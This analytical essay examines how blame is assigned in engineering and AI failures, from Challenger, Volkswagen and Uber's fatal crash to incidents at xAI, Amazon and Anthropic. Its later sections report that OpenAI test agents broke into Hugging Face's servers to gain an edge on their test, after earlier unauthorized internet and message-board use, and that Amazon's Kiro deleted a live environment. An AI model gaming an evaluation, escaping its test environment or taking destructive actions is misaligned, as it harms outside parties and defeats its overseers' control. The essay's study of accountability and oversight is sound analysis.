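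De George's conditions protect people from having to ruin their careers for nothing. But the philosopher Michael Davis pointed out in 1996 that they don't fit Boisjoly's best-known disclosure, his evidence to the commission, because the crew had already died and nobody could prevent that harm. Davis based the duty on complicity instead. He argued that someone whose own work contributes to a serious wrong should reveal it to stop being part of it. By that standard, Liang had a much stronger duty to speak than a Volkswagen accountant who only overheard something about it.

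### What whistleblowing costs

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their responsibilities changed significantly. These cases were public, so people who raised a concern quietly with a manager may have fared better. The figure still shows that fear of retaliation is reasonable. This affects the fourth condition for blame, because an alternative is less reasonable if it will probably end someone's career.

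McDonald and Boisjoly both suffered for their testimony. Thiokol took away McDonald's job and restored his standing only after members of Congress objected. Colleagues shunned Boisjoly, and he soon left the company. A Thiokol executive nevertheless told Congress that the company was proud of its employees' contributions to the investigation, and named both men.

People can be excused for not going public if they would suffer badly for it. That is a weaker excuse for continuing the work, since an engineer can often ask for another assignment or look for another job without accusing anyone. The law can also reduce the harm to people who speak up, as when OSHA ordered Wells Fargo to rehire the manager it had dismissed, though few people can count on that outcome.

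### A duty to object is not liability for everything

Suppose an engineer keeps quiet at a review where an objection would have had a one-in-ten chance of stopping an unsafe launch. She has failed in her duty, and her colleagues can fairly criticize her for staying silent and losing that chance. But she isn't responsible for approving the launch, as a manager who heard such an objection and went ahead anyway would be.

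Holding everyone who knew about a risk liable for the whole disaster would also lead prudent engineers to avoid finding out about risks. They would certainly not write letters like Boisjoly's, which would show what they had known. Executives already benefit from not knowing, and giving engineers the same incentive would be a mistake.

Blame for the past is also separate from responsibility for what happens next. An engineer who joined Volkswagen in 2012 and found the software in her first month would not have been to blame for the cars already on the road. But she could have stopped the fraud more easily than a retired engineer who had helped start it, so her duty to act would have been stronger. People can also go on feeling responsible when they have little to blame themselves for. Bob Ebeling, another of the Thiokol engineers who had opposed the launch, felt guilty about it for three decades.

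Organizations can assign the second kind of responsibility in advance. Thompson (2017) returned to the problem of many hands in *Designing Responsibility* and argued for making particular people responsible for finding and correcting faults in how an organization works. Before the Challenger launch, for example, one person might have had the job of making sure that any objection from a contractor's engineers reached the people making the final decision, and the engineers would have known whom to call.

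Organizational causes explain much of what happened in both cases, but they don't reduce everyone's blame equally. A technician who assembled a booster correctly and had never heard of the problem with the seals deserves no blame. Boisjoly knew as much as anyone and used what little power he had. Lund knew nearly as much and could have withheld his company's approval, so pressure from NASA lessens his blame without removing it. Liang could not have ended the fraud by refusing to work on it, but he controlled his own work and knew what it was for. Hadler had more power than Liang, and the German court gave him a longer sentence. Winterkorn had more power than either. No court has yet settled what he knew, but even if he didn't know about the fraud, he would still have to explain why the head of the company never found out how its engines passed the test.

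## How have companies assigned blame when AI systems fail?

Liang helped design the Volkswagen software and knew what it was for, but people who supervise an automated system often had no part in designing it and may have only seconds to correct it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that they can still end up with most of the blame. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to reduce the force on the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who protects a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it.

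### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

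The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and whenever the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators often encountered people doing so.

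With 1.2 seconds left, the system calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. By then, hard braking could only have made the crash less severe, and Uber had programmed the system not to brake hard for that purpose. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

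Uber had removed other protections. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two sets of radar interfered with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved, its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

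Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. The few checks they made should have worried them, because in less than a year they caught 18 operators using phones against the rules. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, but still had each operator work alone in a self-driving car.

People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as the machine improves. Researchers call this automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the 11-mile test route 73 times in self-driving mode, a total of roughly 800 miles. She was still responsible for choosing to watch a television show, but her employer could have predicted that some operators would stop paying attention.

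The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, went further, calling the actions of both the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). As at Texas City, investigators cited safety culture to criticize the company.

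### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the backup driver, Vasquez, could face charges. The local county had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it handed the case to another county, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In March 2019 the second county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. She recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further, Fortune (2019) reported.

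In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. It also made four changes that had been under its control before the crash: it brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away from the road.

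Vasquez only partly fits the definition of a moral crumple zone. She had no control over the design of the car or of her job, but she could probably have saved Herzberg by watching the road. She was at fault, but she received more of the blame than her share of control justified.

Elish distinguishes a moral crumple zone from an ordinary scapegoat because the way a system divides work between people and machines can create a crumple zone even if no one intends it. Her clearest example is the aircraft autopilot. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

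Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a computerized radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to absorb the blame just after a well-publicized accident. One counterexample is weak evidence for a general rule, but it gives some reason to be wary of explanations that companies offer within a day or two of an accident.

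### xAI and the employee who had not absorbed the culture

In February 2025, people using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new line in its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The line instructed Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI, a rival, and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

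Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved, that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should". But members of the public caught the error after it had gone live. If one new employee could rewrite the instructions of a widely used product without anyone's approval, xAI either had no review of such changes or had one that was easy to skip.

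Babuschkin's remark about culture resembles Holtzman's after Bhopal. Both men blamed an outside culture, Holtzman a country's and Babuschkin a competitor's. It is also doubtful that the employee was simply unfamiliar with xAI. Babuschkin said the employee had thought the change "would help". A newcomer who thought that hiding criticism of the owner would help may have misunderstood the company or understood it well. Nobody outside xAI can tell which, because the employee has not given a public account.

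Three months later it happened again. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball salaries and the renaming of a streaming service. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, violating its policies and "core values". This time the company didn't describe the person, so people couldn't rule out anyone from a new recruit to Musk, the owner. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out that Musk himself often shares claims about violence against white South Africans, though that doesn't show that he ordered the change.

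xAI did say this time that it had a review process for prompt changes, which someone had "circumvented". The company may have introduced the process after February, or it may have had one all along that employees could ignore. It promised extra checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", which suggests that until then they could. It also promised a round-the-clock team to monitor Grok's answers, and said it would publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where people could comment on every change, according to VentureBeat.

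These measures were sensible, and most would have been equally sensible in February. If the February incident really came from one person's unfamiliarity with the culture, there was nothing else to fix.

### Amazon and "user error"

Kiro is an Amazon tool that writes software and can carry out changes by itself. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let it make changes to a system that customers use to track their spending. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report that attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter.

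Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the incident had affected one service in one region and that no customers had asked about it. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and by default Kiro asks for authorization before it acts.

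Employees gave the Financial Times a different explanation. They said AWS had treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and given them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed the second person's approval that would normally be required. One senior employee said there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". It had earlier said, more narrowly, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

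Amazon's label, "user error," points to an individual, but the explanation it gave is organizational. The user was one of Amazon's own engineers, and the access controls were Amazon's. Overly broad permissions are a latent condition, like the packaging plant's interlock that any magnet could defeat. Amazon has not said who set the permissions.

Amazon also called it a "coincidence" that an AI tool was involved. Managers had set a goal for 80% of employees to use Kiro every week and were tracking adoption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The goal gives Amazon's claim some support, because if most engineers use a tool, some outages will involve it by chance. But managers had also pushed engineers toward the tool before requiring a second person to approve its changes to live systems. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted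 the environment by hand, but she would have had to decide that deleting it was a good idea.

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff more training. Peer review limits what any single engineer can do, so requiring it fits poorly with the explanation that the problem was one engineer's mistake. Still, a company can add a safeguard without admitting that its absence caused the accident.

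### Anthropic and the fault that is never an individual's

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. A routine update included a file that let anyone reconstruct about 500,000 lines of the original code, and people copied it thousands of times.

Boris Cherny, who created the tool, wrote that "mistakes happen", and that it is "never an individual's fault - it's the process, the culture, or the infra [infrastructure]". He said that Anthropic should have better automated a manual step in the release, and that his team had already improved the automation, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. A company spokesperson gave the more traditional explanation of "human error".

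Both explanations can be true, since a person can make a mistake at a step that should not have depended on a person. Cherny's is more useful because it identifies something to change. It also protects the developer from blame, and people who expect that protection are probably more willing to report their mistakes.

An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025, and only days before the second leak Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Nolan consulted, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If that is correct, the developer didn't break a rule, but the normal safeguards failed to stop half a million lines of code from leaking.

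### The four questions applied

The table applies the four questions about shifted blame to each company's explanation.

| Explanation | Whose attitudes or conduct does it name? | Who controlled the conditions? | What changed? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2025 | A new employee's | Whoever let one person edit the prompt alone | xAI restored the old prompt | The employee, whom colleagues could probably identify |
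| xAI, May 2025 | An unidentified person's | Whoever ran the review process | xAI promised stricter review, public prompts and monitoring | xAI pays for the monitoring; any penalty is unknown |
| Amazon, December 2025 | One engineer's, as "user error" | Whoever granted the permissions and waived a second approval | Amazon required peer review and added training | The engineer takes the blame; colleagues do the extra reviews |
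| Anthropic, March 2026 | Nobody's in particular | Whoever ran the release process | Anthropic automated more of the release | Anthropic, which lost trade secrets |

xAI's explanation in February does worst. It described the attitude of a junior or at least recent employee, passed over the people who decided how prompt changes worked, and led to no announced change in design. Amazon's explanation also blamed an individual, but its remedy reached the design of the work. This matters for judging the company, because a firm that says "user error" and then restricts everyone's access has done more for safety than one that apologizes for its culture and leaves the access alone.

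Anthropic's explanation does best on the first three questions, but those questions mainly detect whether blame has been shifted onto junior staff. They are less good at detecting when nobody is held responsible. Somebody at Anthropic was responsible for the release process, and after the first leak somebody decided how much effort to put into preventing another. Under Cherny's rule that a failure is never an individual's fault, they are not at fault either. Cherny created the product, so his rule could protect him as well as the developer who made the mistake.

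When xAI cited its "core values" in May, it told people that it disapproved of the change but not who had been in charge of preventing it. This protected senior managers, as Hidden's appeal to "railway culture" had after Clapham.

Cherny's short post was about an honest mistake, and it would be unfair to read it as a complete policy. Taken literally, "never" would also cover someone who leaked the code on purpose. But a company can protect a developer from punishment and still say who owns the release process, what that person will change and by when. Otherwise, the process can fail a third time with no one responsible for fixing it.

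### Putting a human in the loop

Companies often answer worries about an AI system by promising a "human in the loop", someone who checks its output or approves its actions. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that this can shift responsibility without reducing the risk. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends medicines that a patient should not take together. The hospital has made a nurse responsible for checking the chatbot, so people blame the nurse for missing the error instead of blaming the chatbot or whoever chose to use it.

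The nurse's job has changed in a way that makes this likely. She used to apply her own judgement to the patient, and now she must also notice when the software is wrong, often without the information she needs to tell. Kroll and colleagues call this pushing decisions down to operators and users. They think it also happens to software developers, when a company treats safety as adding filters and monitoring and leaves developers or customers to deal with whatever gets through.

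Elish found an early version of this in Tesla's plans for its cars. In 2015 the company proposed that drivers would have to approve each automatic lane change by pressing the turn signal. Kiro's requests for authorization work in much the same way. A request gives an engineer a real chance to stop a bad change, but if she approves it, there is also a record that she agreed.

In March 2026, Amazon decided to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes after its shopping website suffered several serious outages in one week. Customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their features, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note also listed new uses of AI with safeguards "not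 yet fully established" as a contributing factor. In public, however, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that the cause was an engineer who had acted on inaccurate information, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that Amazon's remedy was to have a senior engineer sign off on every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level colleagues. Whether this improves safety depends on how much time the senior engineers get. Suppose one of them receives 40 changes a day and has two hours to review them, or three minutes each. If one change in 200 would cause an outage and she catches four out of five of those, a dangerous change reaches her about once a week and she approves one about every five weeks. She prevents most of the outages, but she has signed off on the change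 behind each one that happens.

Kroll and colleagues prefer to remove hazards through design. They quote advice from 1915 that a machine's guards should make it impossible to proceed until the operator has performed the safe act. Similarly, in software, xAI could block any change to Grok's prompt until a second person approves it, and AWS could prevent an AI tool from deleting a live system regardless of its user's permissions. Neither measure requires anyone to have absorbed a safety culture. Following Silbey, Kroll and colleagues warn that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system that a company can install.

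Kroll and colleagues argue from well-known accidents and do not measure how often people in these roles take the blame. They also defend operators too readily in places. They write that investigators found no departure from procedure at Chernobyl, but the Soviet commission listed violations. They also say that using people as a backup for automation is generally ineffective, which is truer of a driver with two seconds to react than of a nurse who has ten minutes and the patient's full record.

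### When the operator or the access rule really is the cause

Companies that blame a user or an access setting are sometimes right. If AWS had given its engineer narrower permissions, they would have protected the environment from Kiro, and also from a careless engineer or a faulty script. Replacing Kiro with another AI tool without changing the permissions would have fixed very little. Critics who insist that the AI caused the outage make the same mistake as Heinrich, who allowed only one cause per accident.

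An employee can also be the main problem. If the person who changed Grok's prompt in May deliberately got around the review process, most just-culture policies would allow xAI to discipline them, even if the process was weak. Vasquez broke a rule she knew so that she could watch television, not because of a job demand like the carton quota.

Distinguishing such cases from shifted blame requires specific facts, and the companies have most of them. For the AWS outage, those facts include who granted the engineer's permissions, whether the engineer knew how broad they were, and whether Kiro asked before deleting anything. Amazon's internal review of the incident presumably covers at least some of this, but the company has published only the review's conclusion.

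## Could individual AI researchers be blamed for their institutions' failures?

The employees in those cases edited a prompt, ran a coding tool or prepared a release. Researchers at a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, usually work further from the finished product. They design training methods, test models for dangerous behaviour and warn colleagues about what they find. A company might publicly blame a researcher for a safety failure, or dismiss one after a dispute over disclosing information. Other people might hold a researcher morally complicit simply for working there. Disputed dismissals and accusations of complicity have both happened. OpenAI in 2026 is the best place to look for a case of public blame.

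### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The agents were looking for information that would help them pass the test. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on 20 July and announced it the next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several organizational causes. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, both without authorization. On 5 July the security team opened an incident because the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. The leaders handling it did not know about the message board or what it meant, and the tests resumed. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson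 and Ford, 2026) adds that another team had found related evidence on 27 June.

OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run that software on these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This comparison is slightly generous because engineers had improved the software using what they learned from the incident.

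Some employees may have seen the problem coming. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty US House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October. Citing The New York Times, they said two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If this account is accurate, the release schedule had much the same effect as the carton quota.

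OpenAI did not blame any individual in its public account. It promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These remedies change the work instead of the workers' attitudes, so OpenAI's explanation does much better than "user error" on the four questions about shifted blame. But OpenAI did not say who decided to leave the monitoring off. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) complained that the company had reflected too little on its decision-making and safety culture.

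The outside investigation could not fill that gap. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety organization Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists three contributors: Ajeya Cotra, Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt. According to Jackson and Ford, the investigators had six days to examine the activity of about 1,200 agents, and had to use one of OpenAI's own models for much of the reading. OpenAI let them look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May and whatever managers had decided about monitoring before then. A similar limit in the *Costa Concordia* investigations also kept attention on the final events.

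### Three dismissals

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and tested models for misaligned behaviour. Jasmine Wang had helped run the programme that prepares arguments that a model is safe.

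OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said all three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

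Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story to the press about a model design that is harder to monitor, and said they had never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says she was fired for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, IT had failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes.

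According to reports later in October, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, and that police had recently arrested another OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A company in that position has reason to worry about leaks. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting and don't prove a leak, but they destroy records that might have cleared the people who used them.

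Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time, that all three worked on safety, and that two of them had helped investigate the break-in. OpenAI gave the handling of information as its reason but has not published the specific violations. It also says it agrees with the recommendations in their letter, which include continued access for outside auditors. Nobody has accused the three of causing the break-in.

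The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and his colleagues say the investigation had no precedent and the company was writing its policies "in real time". Under Reason's procedure for judging unsafe acts, this question is decisive, because an organization shares the blame when someone breaks an unclear or unworkable rule. Outsiders can't apply this test without the policies and a description of what each person did. Both sides could also be partly right, because a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

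OpenAI has had similar disputes before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024, said he had shared a document with outside researchers for feedback; thezvi covers his account in *OpenAI #8*. KFGO reported in February 2026 that the company had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a planned ChatGPT feature. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she called "absolutely false". These cases are public because the employees contested them, so they can't show what share of the company's dismissals are unfair.

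The three researchers' larger fear is that their former colleagues will stop speaking up. They wrote that "if conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal," everyone is left guessing what is allowed. This fear is plausible, since Dutch air traffic controllers reported fewer incidents after prosecutors charged some of their colleagues, even though the controllers knew what the charge was. But the only evidence that people at OpenAI have stopped speaking up comes from those the company dismissed.

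### What a researcher controls

A researcher at a frontier developer can usually decide how to design an experiment, what an evaluation measures and how to word a warning, but she doesn't set release dates, computing budgets or staffing. When Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, left in 2024, he complained that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Like the panel that examined Texas City, he used "safety culture" to criticize leaders.

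The lack of control matters most in testing. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1.5% of test runs. An evaluator who does 200 runs has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Her managers give her enough computing time for only 40 runs, which cuts the chance to about 45%. She sees nothing wrong, the company releases the model, and it causes serious harm. An investigator who looks for the last person to check the model will find an evaluator who missed the fault.

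She would then be in much the same position as the nurse whom a hospital tells to check a chatbot's advice. How much blame she deserved would depend largely on what she wrote. If she reported that 40 runs were more likely than not to miss a fault this rare, the people who read the report and released the model anyway took the risk. If she wrote only "passed", she hid the limits of her test from them and would share the blame.

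In other ways a researcher is much better placed than a machine operator. She is well paid and can probably find another job in the field. She may also understand the hazard better than anyone else in the company, which gives her more influence but means she can't plead ignorance. She normally has days or weeks to think, while the operator has seconds. She can also get a public hearing that few factory workers could get without a union. In July 2026, after the break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to NPR, and Korbak and his colleagues say 394 of them worked at OpenAI.

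High pay can also make it harder to leave. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he gave up shares worth 85% of his family's wealth to avoid signing an agreement not to criticize the company, according to *OpenAI exodus*, a survey of the departures that spring. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares that employees had already earned. Kokotajlo could afford to give up the shares, but a colleague with a mortgage and a work visa might not have been able to.

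### Stay, object or leave?

Some people think researchers should leave. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, where he worked on pre-training, the first large stage of building a model. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) report in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that he said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. *OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety researchers can no longer improve the company from inside, as they used to say they could, and that pressure now has to come from outside.

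Others defend staying at AI companies, or even joining them. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that even a developer rushing recklessly might let a few safety-minded employees take easy precautions, and that these could matter a lot. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic that year. He accepted that companies like it were building something that might destroy humanity's future, but expected to do more good by helping shape the character of its AI than by staying away. Korbak and his colleagues also urged the people still at OpenAI to keep holding it to its mission, and called its researchers "a frontline defense against things going wrong".

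Resigning can get attention. Coxon's letter drew more than 100 million views within days and united three senators with opposing views on AI behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). But each person can do this only once, and the hundredth such letter will get less attention than the first. Someone who resigns also stops learning what the company is doing.

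Objecting from inside has had mixed results. The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring had identified the right problem, but the company changed its practice only after the break-in. It then paused some of its training and promised outside evaluators regular access. The employees' July letter may have contributed to these changes, but so may embarrassment over the break-in and attention from Congress.

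A less obvious risk of staying is that the job changes gradually. A company is more likely to move a safety researcher toward product work through a series of small requests than to order her to stop working on safety, and no single request will seem worth a fight. She could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave and telling a friend outside the company.

Complicity is harder to assess at AI companies than it was at Volkswagen. The engineers there knew they were helping to deceive a regulator, which was plainly wrong. Training a frontier model is legal, and informed people disagree about whether it does more harm than good. Someone who believes the work endangers everyone and does it anyway for the money deserves serious blame, while a colleague who sincerely thinks her tests make a disaster less likely may be mistaken but isn't knowingly taking part in a wrong.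 Judging everyone at these companies alike would ignore that difference, as well as whether a researcher makes models more powerful or looks for faults in them.

### What the law protects

In 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Laws passed since then have given them only part of what they asked for.

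California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers. An employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic" risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. If she can show that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and keep those who use it informed.

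SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not cover contractors. The three people OpenAI dismissed would probably qualify, but a pre-training researcher like Coxon might not. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, though mainly when they report a suspected breach of the law.

A bigger gap is that the Act doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, the public or outside safety groups. METR is not a regulator, so if OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for what he told METR, SB 53 would help him only if he could show that a report to a manager or an official had also contributed to his dismissal. An equally important limit is that the law can stop executives from punishing an employee who tells them that nobody is monitoring a test, but it doesn't require them to start monitoring it.

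American federal law offers some narrower protection. An employee can reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI even when no specific law has been broken.

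European Union whistleblower law covers more people, including contractors and former employees. It also protects some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. But an employee who believes that a model is dangerous though legal has a much weaker claim to protection.

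### Has any researcher taken the blame?

No frontier AI developer seems to have publicly blamed a named researcher for a safety failure. The closest case is the unnamed xAI employee whom the company blamed for changing Grok's prompt, but that was an unapproved edit to a product, not research. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in to its models' behaviour and its own processes, and dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni on a different charge. On the present evidence, it would therefore be wrong to call them scapegoats for the break-in, even if OpenAI turns out to have treated them unfairly.

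The parallel with the Texas City operators is still a forecast, and there are reasons to doubt it. AI researchers are expensive to replace, their colleagues have shown they will protest together, and their companies need the trust of the people who test their models. SB 53 also imposes fines on developers, not individual employees.

No AI failure has yet led to a criminal investigation like those that followed Texas City and the 737 MAX crashes. If one does, prosecutors will look for someone whose knowledge they can prove. An executive who approved a faster schedule may have left little record of what he knew about a particular test, but the evaluator's name will be on the report that the company gave to the regulator. Mark Forkner was in roughly the same position as the evaluator at Boeing.
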